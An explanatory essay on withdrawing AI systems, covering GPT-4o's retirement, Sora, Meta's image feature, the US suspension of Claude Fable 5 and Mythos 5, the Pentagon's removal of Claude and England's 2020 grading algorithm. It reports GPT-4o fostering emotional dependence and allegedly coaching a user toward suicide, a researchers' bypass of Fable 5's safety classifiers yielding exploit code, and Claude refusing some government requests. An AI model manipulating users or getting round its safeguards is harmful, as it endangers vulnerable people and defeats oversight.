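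Even if withdrawing a system would benefit society as a whole, the people who lose from it may have more influence than those who gain. Suppose the minister who wants an agency to stop using an AI model for benefit claims finds that this would cost 1,000 people, including the supplier's staff and the agency's managers, a total of £20 million, and save 30 million taxpayers a total of £60 million in mistaken payments. Each loser would be £20,000 worse off and each taxpayer £2 better off. The losers would have good reason to lobby, write to newspapers and go to court, but hardly any taxpayer would do so for £2.

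The harms of withdrawal usually come before the benefits, which also favours keeping the system. Claimants notice a backlog in the first week, and the supplier loses its contract on a known date. The benefits come later and are often errors that never happen, so nobody can identify the people who avoided them. A government may itself be among the users with the most to lose, as the US military was with Anthropic's Claude.

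In *Dismantling the Welfare State?* (1994), the political scientist Paul Pierson studied why Ronald Reagan and Margaret Thatcher found it so difficult to cut social spending. The programmes had created large groups of beneficiaries, who had organisations to represent them and had planned their lives around the payments. Political scientists call this policy feedback, because a policy changes the politics that will decide its future.

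Pierson's comparison of pensions suggests that older programmes are harder to cut. In 1986 the British government made deep cuts to the state earnings-related pension, which had begun only in 1978 and on which few pensioners yet relied. The main American public pension was decades older and proved much harder to cut. The two countries differed in other ways, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of age. Still, it suggests that a government with doubts about an AI system has good reason to act before people have built careers and budgets around it.

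Feedback can also strengthen opposition to a system. People it has harmed and workers who fear for their jobs may organise, and their case may become stronger as use spreads. Whether defenders or opponents gain more over time depends on how visible and concentrated the harm is. Diffuse harms, such as a slow decline in pupils' learning, are likely to produce the weakest opposition.

### Dependence without a decision

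Gradual release may help people catch dangerous faults, but it may also let dependence on the system build up without anyone deciding to accept that dependence.

Suppose that 100 case workers at the benefits agency each process 100 claims a month, and could manage 125 in an emergency. Every quarter, the agency gives the model another 4% of the claims and lets four case workers go. For the first five quarters, the remaining staff could still cope if the model were withdrawn, since 80 people processing 125 claims each can handle all 10,000. After the sixth quarter, they would fall behind by 500 claims a month, and after five years by 7,500. Nobody chose to make the model indispensable, since the sixth step was the same size as the others and would have looked just as sensible.

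*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, argues that incremental AI development could erode human influence over the economy, culture and the state until people can't recover it. The paper calls this a possible existential catastrophe, and one that could happen without a sudden leap in capability or an openly hostile AI. Institutions have had to serve people partly because they needed workers, customers, taxpayers and soldiers. As AI takes over these roles, institutions lose a reason to respond to what people want, and people lose the means to change course. Kulveit and colleagues think preventing this would take international coordination, comprehensive regulation and new basic research.

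*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of gradual scenarios, replies that they assume, openly or implicitly, that AI keeps advancing without interruption while people lose influence. Progress does get interrupted, as when OpenAI paused training in 2026. But security incidents prompted that pause, and the scenario that Kulveit and colleagues describe could unfold without any such warning. Such pauses are therefore only weak evidence that people would stop a slow loss of influence.

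Supporters of iterative deployment could also reply that small steps give people more chances to notice a problem. This is true if somebody measures the right thing. The benefits agency would notice a rise in errors in its claims, because it has reason to count them. It might not notice that it could no longer work without the model unless it regularly checked how many claims its staff could process alone.

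Abrupt deployment also creates dependence. An agency that handed all its claims to a model in one day and dismissed its staff would immediately depend on it. Gradual release is safer than that and leaves more time to change course, but it may never present anyone with a clear decision. There is some evidence that individuals do worse without AI after using it. It is reasonable to infer from this that an agency could become unable to function without its model. Concluding that a society could become unable to govern itself requires several more assumptions, including that voters would lose control of the state before they objected.

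When a deployment has a fixed end date, its operators have to decide whether to continue it. Zhou reports that her hospital tried an AI colonoscopy system for three months. Doctors found adenomas in 40.1% of examinations with the system and 41.8% without it, a difference that was not statistically significant. The endoscopy unit did not continue using it. Stopping was easy partly because the system had shown no benefit. The choice would have been harder if the system had worked well but caused some slower harm.

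## What happened when companies withdrew AI products people were using?

Between August 2025 and July 2026, OpenAI and Meta withdrew three AI products: the GPT-4o model in ChatGPT, the video app Sora, and a feature that made pictures of Instagram users. The companies hosted all three themselves, so they could switch them off at any time. OpenAI still needed two attempts to retire GPT-4o. Meta withdrew its Instagram feature after three days.

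### The first attempt to retire GPT-4o

OpenAI launched GPT-4o in May 2024. It was ChatGPT's default model for 451 days, as Wu (2026) calculates in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*. On 7 August 2025 OpenAI made GPT-5 the default and removed GPT-4o and several other older models from its consumer apps. Willison (2025), in *The surprise deprecation of GPT-4o for ChatGPT consumers*, looked at reactions on a ChatGPT forum the next day and found that the loss of GPT-4o was the biggest complaint.

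Others protested on X under the hashtag #keep4o. Within days OpenAI brought the model back, but only for paying subscribers. According to Daily Dot's *ChatGPT retiring specific models ahead of Valentine's Day*, Altman admitted that removing old models so suddenly had been a mistake. TechBriefly's *OpenAI to retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT next month* (2026) reports that he also promised "plenty of notice" before any future retirement of GPT-4o.

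*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) studied 1,482 English-language posts that used the hashtag between 6 and 14 August. Two researchers read every post and checked it for ten attitudes to the model. About 27% of posts showed emotional attachment, and 13% showed what Lai calls instrumental dependency, or reliance on the model as a tool. Lai's category includes feeling respected or understood by the model, so the 13% figure overstates how many people needed GPT-4o for work. Only 3.7% of posts mentioned getting more done or automating tasks.

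The posts came from 381 accounts, and ten of those accounts wrote 28% of the posts. People who were happy with GPT-5 had little reason to use the hashtag, so the study describes the protesters rather than ChatGPT's users in general.

Loss aversion would lead some people to object to any removal, but Lai also found signs that the lack of choice made this one worse. Of the 31 posts that described the change with words like "forced" or "imposed", 52% also appealed to users' rights or consent, compared with about 15% of the other posts. The evidence is thin, because 31 posts is a small sample and Lai's word search missed about nine in ten of the posts in which human readers had found a complaint about lost choice.

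### The second attempt

OpenAI soon restricted how people could use the restored model. In September 2025 it confirmed that ChatGPT might switch to another model during sensitive or emotional conversations, regardless of which model the user had selected. Questions about GPT-4o dominated a livestream in October, where Altman promised that paying adults would keep access for now. On 29 January 2026 OpenAI announced that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February.

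OpenAI (2026) said it withdrew GPT-4o because it had built much of what people liked about the model into newer ones, which let users adjust warmth and enthusiasm, and because only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. It did not give safety as a reason, but officials had said in internal meetings that they found it hard to contain the model's potential for harm, according to *Inside OpenAI's decision to kill the AI model that people loved*, a Wall Street Journal report republished by To Vima.

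A California judge had recently consolidated 13 lawsuits against OpenAI involving ChatGPT users who had killed themselves, attempted suicide, suffered mental breakdowns or, in at least one case, killed someone else. The mother of one man who died alleged that GPT-4o had coached him towards suicide. The plaintiffs' lawyers said the lawsuits had pushed OpenAI to act, though they have an obvious interest in saying so. But Altman himself had said in October that the model was harming some users.

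The Human Line Project, a support group, told the Journal that most of the 300 cases of chatbot-related delusions it had collected involved GPT-4o. But GPT-4o was the default in a very popular product for over a year, so it would probably have featured in many of the cases even if it was no more harmful than other models.

Some users believed that GPT-4o had saved their lives. One told the Journal that the model had talked him out of a suicide attempt. The Journal attributed both the model's popularity and its dangers to its tendency to form emotional connections with people by mirroring and encouraging them. OpenAI had trained updates to the model on users' preferences, collected from millions of comparisons between pairs of answers.

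*Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) reports one researcher's warning that this kind of attachment is a safety concern, because a model tuned to people's emotions can lead them to oppose its retirement. On that view, a large protest is a reason to go ahead with the withdrawal. But people also protest when they lose something that was good for them, so we can't tell from the size of a protest whether the attachment was harmful.

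The best evidence of benefit has a similar weakness. In a survey for the *GPT 4o Accessibility Impacts Report*, 65% of 362 GPT-4o users with disabilities or other conditions described the model as a significant or critical aid. But users who depended on it most had much more reason to respond than those who had switched to another model without trouble. The survey shows that GPT-4o mattered a great deal to some disabled people, but not how many.

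### How many people is 0.1%?

OpenAI did not publish the number of users behind its 0.1% figure or say whether it meant daily or weekly users. Eastern Eye's *OpenAI retires ChatGPT-4o, leaving loyal users grappling with loss* estimated about 100,000 people, assuming that ChatGPT had roughly 100 million weekly users. That base is almost certainly too low, since OpenAI had reported 500 million weekly users in spring 2025, and 0.1% of that would be 500,000 people. ContentGrip's *OpenAI retires GPT-4o amid backlash over AI emotional dependency* estimated 800,000, which implies a base of 800 million. The Journal's more cautious estimate, that the share could amount to hundreds of thousands of people, is the safest.

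The percentage is also a poor measure of how many people wanted the model. Usage was low partly because OpenAI had made GPT-4o harder to reach. By January, only subscribers paying at least $20 a month could use it in ChatGPT, and they had to select it from a submenu for every new chat. If 5% of ChatGPT's users paid for it and OpenAI calculated its figure as a share of all users, that 0.1% would be 2% of those who could choose GPT-4o. A daily figure also leaves out many people who used the model only once or twice a week.

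### Why the protest worked only once

The protest failed in February, but apparently not because it was weaker than in August. Wu collected 61,846 original posts with the #keep4o hashtag, written by 6,270 accounts between August 2025 and March 2026, and found that posting peaked around the final removal. The hashtag was new in August, so this count may miss more of the early anger. Petitions also drew more than 20,000 signatures. Some outlets described a single petition of that size, but the Journal counted more than half a dozen, and some people may have signed several.

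Two weeks' notice didn't calm people down either. This counts somewhat against the idea that the suddenness of the August removal caused most of the anger, although two weeks is hardly "plenty of notice". OpenAI gave more notice for some later retirements. Its *Model Release Notes* list 30 days for GPT-4.5 and 90 days for o3.

A more important difference may be what OpenAI knew. In August it had just removed the model most people used by default, and it couldn't tell how many subscribers would cancel. By January it had seen nearly everyone move to newer models. A small group with strong feelings may succeed while a company is unsure how many other customers agree with them, but fail once it knows that few do.

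Such a group may cost a company little, as a hypothetical example shows. If 300,000 people use the old model and each pays $20 a month, they bring in $6 million a month. If one in ten cancels when the model is withdrawn, the company loses $600,000 a month, or $7.2 million a year. A company that already faces 13 lawsuits might well accept that loss to reduce the risk of more.

OpenAI believed the alternatives had also improved, and said that complaints in August had directly shaped GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. Many of the remaining users disagreed. Some told The Guardian, in *OpenAI retired its most seductive chatbot* (2026), that they could copy a companion's memories and quirks to another company's model, but that nothing compared with GPT-4o. Among the posts in Wu's study that gave a reason for keeping the model, 28% cited the lack of an equivalent alternative and 37% cited trust or an ongoing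 relationship. Only 2.3% of all posts with interpretable content were mainly about what to use instead. These shares are approximate because Wu classified the posts with another AI model, GPT-4o mini, and has so far only partly checked its classifications against a human reader's.

OpenAI's reversal in August was also only partial. Free users lost GPT-4o for good that month, and subscribers lost it for some sensitive conversations in September and altogether in February. This resembled a staged release in reverse, whether or not OpenAI planned it. Each step left fewer people with a reason to oppose the next one. The gradual withdrawal also kept a model that OpenAI considered harmful to some users available for another six months.

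### Meta's Instagram feature and Sora

Meta launched its Muse Image generator on 7 July 2026 with a feature that let people tag any adult's public Instagram account and create pictures of that person. Meta turned the feature on by default for public accounts, according to the Identity Theft Resource Center's *The Weekly Breach Breakdown* (2026). Account holders could opt out in their settings, but Meta did not notify them when someone used their likeness. *Meta's new AI image maker draws fire over consent* (Axios, 2026) reported criticism from privacy advocates and representatives of celebrities.

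On 10 July Meta ended the feature and admitted that it had "missed the mark" (Bueno Rebolledo and Dey, *Meta scraps AI image feature days after launch following privacy backlash*). The pressure on Meta came from people who appeared in the pictures, or might have, and they lost nothing when the feature was removed. With GPT-4o, most of the public pressure came from people who wanted to keep using the product. Meta's users had also had only three days to get used to the feature. But removing it could not recall pictures they had already saved or shared.

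OpenAI launched Sora as a standalone app in autumn 2025, hoping to build a social network around AI-generated videos. The app reached a million downloads faster than ChatGPT had, but by January downloads had fallen 45%, according to Axios' *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app* (2026). On 24 March 2026, about six months after the launch, OpenAI announced that it would close the app.

An OpenAI spokesperson told Engadget that the company was narrowing its focus as demand for computing power grew (*OpenAI is shutting down its Sora video generation app*). Sora's researchers would keep working on simulating the physical world, to help develop robots. OpenAI also decided to end the service that let other companies build on Sora. According to Field (2026), *OpenAI shuts down Sora video generator, civil society critiques lack of redress*, OpenAI dropped its plans to put video generation into ChatGPT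 as well.

Disney had more at stake than most Sora users. Three months before the shutdown announcement, it had agreed to license more than 200 characters for use in Sora and to invest $1 billion in OpenAI. Its staff were still working on Sora projects half an hour before the announcement, according to the reports collected in eWeek's *From 1M Downloads to Shutdown*. The deal collapsed before any money changed hands. Having a large partner did not stop OpenAI from withdrawing Sora, but Disney had not yet built much of its business around the product.

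### What best explains the differences

The length of time a product had been in use may partly explain whether its withdrawal lasted. Meta's feature had existed for three days and Sora's app for six months, and both withdrawals stood. GPT-4o had been in ChatGPT for 15 months when OpenAI first tried to remove it. But if time in use were the main obstacle, OpenAI's second attempt, six months later, should have been harder than the first.

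Emotional attachment explains who protested better than it explains what the companies did. GPT-4o's users were still grieving publicly in February, but OpenAI removed the model anyway. That decision was probably easier because subscribers could switch to GPT-5.2 in the same app. The availability of substitutes mattered much less to Meta, which was responding to complaints from people who didn't need its feature.

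Commercial interest could explain all four decisions, but it is very easy to fit to a decision after the event. Bringing GPT-4o back for subscribers protected revenue, and removing it later cost little and reduced a legal risk. Closing Sora freed computing power, and Meta gave up a minor feature to end a damaging dispute. If OpenAI had kept GPT-4o in February, though, subscription revenue would have seemed an equally good explanation. A fair test would need the companies' own estimates, made before each decision, of what they would lose by withdrawing the product and by keeping it.

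Three products are too few to separate these explanations, especially since the oldest also had the most attached users. All three were also withdrawn. If a company wants to withdraw a product but keeps it for fear of losing customers, outsiders may never find out, so the known cases probably make withdrawal look easier than it is.

These were also mainly consumer products, whose users could lose a companion or a hobby without an organisation having to stop work. OpenAI gave organisations longer to adjust, even though they also had newer models to move to. According to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*, business, enterprise and education customers could keep using GPT-4o in Custom GPTs (versions of ChatGPT set up for particular tasks) until 3 April, seven weeks longer than individual subscribers.

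## What happened when the US government ordered AI models out of use?

OpenAI and Meta chose to withdraw their products and could reverse those decisions. In 2026 the US government twice ordered models made by Anthropic to be withdrawn. Anthropic switched off Claude Fable 5 for every customer on the day it received one of these orders, and switched it back on 19 days later. The Pentagon took more than seven months to stop using Claude, even though its leaders wanted to stop.

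### Export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. They were the same underlying model with different safeguards. Fable 5 went on general release, while the less restricted Mythos 5 went only to a few Project Glasswing partners. At 5:21 p.m. on 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department that barred foreign nationals from using either model. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the letter gave no specific details of the security concern.

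The department used export control law, which can require a company to get a licence before sending sensitive technology abroad. It used an "is informed" letter, which privately tells one company that it now needs a licence for something it could previously export without one. Cyber Security News' *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5* reports that the department invoked a power to place interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. Giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States can also count as an export, so the order covered Anthropic's foreign employees.

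The State, Defense and Energy departments review ordinary licence applications, but Under Secretary Kessler, who is in charge of export controls at the Commerce Department, said that an "is informed" letter did not need their formal sign-off, according to S&P Global. In *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the law firm Mayer Brown called the use of export controls on AI models, and on access to them, unprecedented. The legal basis is also unsettled, as an essay published by the Harvard Law Review points out. When somebody abroad sends a prompt to a hosted model and gets a reply, the model stays on the company's servers, so it isn't clear that the company has exported anything.

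CADE Project's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* notes that the order did not require a general shutdown. But Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. Blocking foreign internet addresses would not have been enough, because the order applied to a German engineer in Boston as much as to one in Berlin. Anthropic therefore disabled both models for everyone and left its other models running.

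### A narrow bypass or a security risk?

The order followed a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the researchers got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic then tried the same tasks on other models and reported that many less capable ones could find the same flaws, and that every model it tested could produce the same demonstration.

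Anthropic's defence also depended on how its safeguards work. Fable 5 uses classifiers, smaller AI systems that monitor conversations and block requests about dangerous cybersecurity tasks. Anthropic set them to block many requests that were probably harmless, so that someone who got slightly past them would still be some way from anything dangerous. It said the Amazon technique had reached only this safety margin and produced routine defensive work. According to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return*, Anthropic argued throughout that the flaw did not justify a full shutdown.

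The administration feared hostile actors could bypass the safeguards and misuse the models, according to Bove (2026) in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*. Kessler said the order was based on the government's own evaluation of the risks of spreading the model. The Next Web also mentions a possible worry, attributed to anonymous sources, that a group linked to China might gain access to Mythos.

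Anthropic's comparison is good evidence that the tasks in Amazon's report were not very dangerous. If weaker models could do them, suspending Fable 5 did little to prevent them. The comparison is weaker evidence about the technique, since a method that unlocks one mild task might, with more work, unlock a worse one. The government had some reason to suspend the model while it investigated that risk, especially as few customers could have come to depend on a three-day-old product. But its letter gave Anthropic little to respond to, and the government could have ordered tests before cutting off access.

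Neither side was neutral. Anthropic was assessing its own product while preparing to go public, and the administration was already fighting the company in court over the Pentagon's ban on Claude. Bove also cites a Politico report that the government had asked Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 voluntarily and that Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, had resisted. If that is right, Anthropic could have withdrawn the model at any time but did so only under a legal order.

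### The price of bringing Fable 5 back

The government relaxed the controls in two steps. On 26 June it let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a list of more than 100 American companies and federal agencies. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported that their foreign employees could use it too. On 30 June the government lifted the controls on both models, and Fable 5 returned to users worldwide the next day.

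By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that it said blocked the Amazon technique in more than 99% of cases. When the classifier blocks a request, the user gets a notice and an answer from an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic also said that researchers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation had tested both the new safeguards and those in place when the government ordered the suspension, and considered both extremely strong.

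The new classifier also blocks more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. Anthropic did not publish the size of the increase, but even a small one could affect many people. Suppose users send a million coding requests a day, 100 of which use the forbidden technique, and the new classifier wrongly blocks an extra 1% of the rest. It would stop 99 of the 100 attempts and interrupt about 10,000 more harmless requests. The answer from Opus 4.8 makes each interruption less disruptive, but a programmer who wanted the stronger model still doesn't get it.

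Anthropic also committed to giving the government earlier access to powerful new models and their safeguards, sharing information about serious bypasses quickly, and providing staff and computing power for joint research. With Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, it began drafting a scale for the severity of a bypass. The rating would depend on how far the bypass takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into a real attack, and how easily others could find it. Anthropic complained that governments had no agreed standard for when to act, and this scale could supply one. But companies that sell AI models would then be helping to decide how serious the faults in their own models are.

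None of these commitments would let Anthropic check a user's nationality. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* noted that it was still unclear what Anthropic had changed to keep foreign nationals out. Unless the company has since found a way to exclude them, a similar order would probably shut everyone out again. Tech Policy Press' *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos But Major Questions Remain* describes export controls as a blunt tool, and this case is a good example, since excluding foreigners meant shutting down a model for Americans too.

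The effect on users is hard to judge. The Next Web assumed that paying customers went elsewhere during the suspension but gave no numbers, and Anthropic's account of the redeployment included no usage figures. Unlike ChatGPT during Italy's ban, Fable 5 disappeared everywhere at once, so economists would have to compare its heavy users with people who had hardly tried it. Three days is very little time to tell the two groups apart.

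### The dispute over Claude at the Pentagon

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the Pentagon also used Claude Gov, a set of models made for national security work, from March 2025. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million.

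That autumn the two sides discussed a wider deployment, and the Pentagon asked Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses" of its models. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and on mass surveillance of Americans. It argued that Claude was not reliable enough to select and attack targets alone, and that AI had made possible forms of surveillance that existing law did not address.

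Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated for the Pentagon, replied that federal law and Pentagon policy already barred both uses (Michigan Public, *President Trump bans U.S. government from using Anthropic*, 2026). In that case Anthropic's restrictions would have made little difference to the military, but officials objected to a supplier having any say. They argued that the military must be free to decide on every lawful use of a tool it has bought. But an anonymous source told Axios (*Pentagon blacklists Anthropic, labels AI company "supply chain risk"*, 2026) that the Pentagon's final offer would have required Anthropic to allow the analysis of Americans' locations, web browsing and financial records bought from data brokers. If so, the two sides disagreed about a practical use of Claude as well as who should decide.

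On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately, but gave departments such as the Pentagon six months to phase it out. About an hour later Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that he was having Anthropic designated a supply-chain risk, a label the government normally applies to companies from hostile countries. He also said that nobody who did business with the military could do any business with Anthropic.

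Sources date the designation differently because it took several steps. Hegseth announced it on 27 February and signed it on 3 March, and Anthropic received the letter on 4 March. The Pentagon confirmed it publicly on 5 March, according to Michigan Public's *Pentagon labels AI company Anthropic a supply chain risk* (2026). The memo that put it into practice is dated 5 March in the court's account and 6 March in CBS News' *Internal Pentagon memo orders military commanders to remove Anthropic AI technology*.

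The memo gave commanders 180 days to remove Anthropic's products from all Pentagon systems, including those for nuclear weapons and missile defence. Contractors had the same period to stop using the products on Pentagon work. Only the department's chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, could grant exemptions. She would consider one only for a critical activity that directly supported national security operations and had no workable alternative, and the unit requesting it had to submit a plan for reducing the risk. Centralising exemptions makes it harder for each office to decide that its own work is indispensable.

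### Removing Claude from military work

Many civilian agencies acted within days. The government's personnel office blocked Claude on 27 February, the Department of Veterans Affairs suspended it on 3 March, and the Treasury had removed Anthropic's models by the end of that week. Some agencies had not worked out beforehand what they would lose. The health department told staff on 2 March to "understand dependencies and identify potential alternatives", after announcing that it would disable the product.

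At the Pentagon, Claude had become part of other software. Palantir, a defence contractor, runs the Maven Smart System, which the Pentagon uses to organise intelligence such as satellite images and drone footage. Analysts used Claude and other models for tasks such as helping to identify possible targets. According to a Reuters report in Military Times, Palantir had built many of Maven's prompts and workflows (series of automated tasks) with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, and would have to replace Claude with another model and rebuild parts of its software.

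A model is much quicker to replace than the workflows around it. Suppose an intelligence unit can connect a new model in an afternoon but has 200 workflows written for the old one. A prompt that worked well with Claude may produce different answers from another model, so someone has to check each workflow. If each takes one person two days, a team of five will need 80 working days, or 16 weeks. Until the team finishes, the unit must either keep the old model running or do some of the work another way. One official told Reuters that staff were already using Microsoft Excel for some searches of large datasets that they had previously done with Claude.

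Replacement systems also need security approval. Joe Saunders, the head of the government contractor RunSafe Security, estimated that certifying a replacement for an existing system could take 12 to 18 months. Claude would not necessarily stay in use that long, but the estimate suggested that some units would have to either miss the deadline for removing it or work without a certified replacement.

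Staff resistance slowed the removal. Some Pentagon employees and contractors thought Claude was better than its rivals, and one contractor complained that Grok, a model from Elon Musk's xAI, gave inconsistent answers to the same question. Others delayed because they were still building workflows with Claude, or because they expected the government and Anthropic to settle. The chief information officer of one federal agency planned to go slowly for the second reason.

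Employees who delayed replacing the model had reason to expect a settlement. On 4 March, the day after Hegseth signed the designation, Michael wrote to Amodei that the two sides were "very close". In April senior White House officials held talks with Amodei about working together on Mythos. An employee who spent months rebuilding a workflow would have wasted the effort if the old model returned. Each sign of a settlement therefore made delay more sensible. Loss aversion and laziness may also have played a part, but the resistance can be explained without them.

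The war with Iran probably mattered as well. The United States and Israel attacked Iran the day after Trump's order, and the military was using Claude to sort through intelligence. Few commanders would choose the first weeks of a war to replace a tool their analysts relied on.

### The missed deadline

Hegseth had predicted a "seamless transition" within six months. That deadline passed on 27 August, and the memo's 180 days ended in the first days of September. On 10 September, Michael told reporters that about 90% of the work on classified systems had moved to other models and that the rest would follow by the end of the month. Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, also quotes him as saying that the work on Maven had moved "months ago".

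On 5 October a Pentagon official told the BBC that the department had stopped using Anthropic's products. The BBC had asked because several people familiar with the matter said Claude was still in wide use. According to its report, republished by MyJoyOnline as *Pentagon stops using Anthropic AI tools after blacklisting company, BBC told*, the military had used Claude as recently as the week before, including in operations against Iran. Several of these sources described Claude as embedded in Maven, which is hard to reconcile with Michael's account. Some parts of Maven may have moved off Claude long before others, or one side may be wrong. Michael had an interest in presenting the change as a success, and contractors who had worked with Claude may have had an interest in presenting it as indispensable.

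Lauren Kahn, a former defence official now at Georgetown University, told the BBC that the delay showed how hard it is to remove AI tools once they are part of other systems. This explanation is plausible, but the Pentagon gave no reason for the delay, and the war, the hope of a settlement and the court cases could each have contributed. The Pentagon announced that it had stopped using the models only ten days after a ruling in its favour on 25 September, which may have removed the reason for delay for any officials who were waiting for the courts.

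The removal was not seamless, but it was faster than Saunders's estimate might have suggested. It took about 220 days from Trump's order to the Pentagon's statement, roughly 40 days more than Hegseth had allowed. That is fairly quick for a large organisation at war to replace its main AI supplier on classified systems. It is less certain how well the replacements work. Michael said that Maven's users preferred newer versions of ChatGPT to Claude and found Grok much faster than either. He published no comparison of accuracy or output, and Anthropic's admirers had also offered mainly opinions.

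### The court rulings

Hegseth had designated Anthropic a risk under two laws, and Anthropic challenged the designations in separate courts. On 27 August the California district court ruled that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its public criticism. It also found that Anthropic did not meet the definition of a supply-chain risk in one of the two laws, which concerns sabotage by an "adversary".

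The second law refers to "any person". On 25 September, in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), a panel of the D.C. Circuit appeals court upheld the designation under that law by two votes to one. The majority thought the Pentagon could reasonably worry that Claude might refuse a task in an emergency, because Anthropic trains restrictions into its models and these had stopped Claude from carrying out government requests before. According to MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon's Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*, Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson objected in her dissent that Congress had written the law for threats such as foreign sabotage, not for a company that is open about its safety restrictions.

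The Pentagon can therefore continue to exclude Claude. Anthropic asked for a rehearing on 13 October and said the blacklisting had cost it billions of dollars in business, according to CNA's *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon's security risk branding*. On 18 November the government urged the full court to refuse, as Foretek (2026) reports in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*.

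Michael had warned in March that Anthropic might disable or alter its model during a military operation. In the litigation, Anthropic gave the California district court evidence that it could not access, change or shut down a model once the military had deployed it, and the government did not rebut this evidence. The government later dropped the claim, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). This arrangement protects the military from a supplier cutting it off in the middle of a war. It also means that if Anthropic discovered a serious fault in Claude Gov, it could warn the Pentagon and offer a new version but could not withdraw the old one itself.

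### Why one withdrawal took hours and the other months

Fable 5 had been in use for three days and Claude had been in military use since 2024, so time in use is consistent with the difference. But the two cases differ in so many other ways that time alone explains little. The civilian agencies are a closer comparison because they were under the same presidential order and used models from the same company. Many of them cut off access within days, probably because their staff mostly used Claude as a separate tool that an administrator could block. Even this comparison is imperfect, because the Pentagon had explicit permission to take six months and people tend to use the time they have.

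The number of people who had to act also differed. Anthropic ran Fable 5 itself and could disable it for every customer at once. At the Pentagon, each command had to find out where it used Claude, as did contractors whose products contained it. Within days of the order, ten companies backed by the investor J2 Ventures had stopped using Claude for defence work and were replacing it, according to Capital Brief's *Defence tech companies drop Claude after Pentagon blacklists Anthropic*. But one slow contractor can keep a model in use for everyone who depends on its software, as Palantir might have done with Maven.

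Substitutes were available in both cases. Fable 5's users could go back to Opus 4.8 the same evening. The Pentagon had just approved xAI for classified work and soon signed a deal with OpenAI, but it still had to fit the new models into its systems. Michael said that the Pentagon's reliance on a single model had been a mistake regardless of the dispute, because that model might have fallen behind. If two models had already been running in Maven, the Pentagon could have moved work from one to the other much sooner. A second supplier gives less protection against a fault that all the models share, such as a tendency to report targets with too much confidence.

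Both orders therefore tested only whether people could give up one company's model, not whether they could work without AI. The return to Excel came closest to testing that, but an anonymous official's remark about it doesn't measure how much slower the work became.

Anthropic and its customers were outside the government, so they had to persuade it to restore access to the models, and Anthropic could offer a new safeguard and closer cooperation in return. Pentagon staff who wanted the models back could not reverse Hegseth's order, but they had to carry it out and could do so slowly. A government that withdraws a system from its own offices may find this kind of resistance harder to deal with than a public campaign, because staff can delay without announcing it.

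The two cases show that the US government has some capacity to withdraw AI models, even from military work in wartime. They are much weaker evidence that it would be willing to withdraw one that was causing serious harm. The Fable 5 order followed a report about a weakness in the model's safeguards, and the Pentagon's followed a contract disagreement, but neither followed proven large-scale harm. In the first case, Anthropic and its customers also bore most of the burden, which made the order easier to give. Officials might hesitate much longer if their own departments needed the model and they were on good terms with the company that made it.

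The Pentagon's conduct can even support a pessimistic view. Davies had warned that using Claude could bring "potential catastrophic risks to the warfighter", yet the military kept using it in a war for about seven months. If its leaders believed the warning, they accepted a danger they had called unacceptable, because the tool was too useful to drop at once. The California district court found no sign that the government really feared sabotage, and thought it had wanted to make an example of Anthropic. If the court was right, the Pentagon was never responding to a danger, so its slow removal of Claude isn't evidence of how it would respond to a real one.

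## Why have some government algorithms been cancelled in days and others after years?

The Pentagon needed more than seven months to remove a model its own leaders wanted gone. When governments did not want to stop an automated system, the pressure had to come from the public, the press or the courts. In England, such pressure ended an exam-grading algorithm within days of its first A-level results. In Australia, Robodebt, a scheme that automatically raised debts against welfare recipients, ran for about four years, nearly three of them after heavy public criticism had begun.

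### England's exam grades

The British government cancelled England's summer exams in March 2020 because of the pandemic. Ofqual, the exam regulator, had to base grades on evidence of how pupils would probably have performed (*Awarding GCSE, AS & A levels in summer 2020*, 2020). Teachers submitted the grade they expected for each pupil and ranked the pupils in each subject. An algorithm then calculated how many of each grade a school should receive and assigned them in rank order. Ofqual (2020) decided to put more weight on a school's past results than on its teachers' grades where it expected this to predict exam results better. It made no allowance for schools that were improving, because it thought this could be unfair.

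Suppose that 10% of a school's chemistry pupils usually got an A, and that its teachers expected As for six of this year's 20. If this year's pupils had done no better at a younger age than earlier pupils had, the algorithm would award about two As. The pupil ranked third would not get an A, however good her work was, because of how earlier pupils had done.

Ofqual wanted to stop schools that graded generously from gaining an unfair advantage, and 89% of respondents to its consultation agreed with the model's aims. But Schools Week's *John Dickens* (2021), a set of released correspondence, includes an advance warning that the method would judge pupils on their schools' past attainment "and not on individual merit". Ofqual withheld the precise details of the model until results days (Ofqual, 2020), so schools had little chance to check its effects beforehand.

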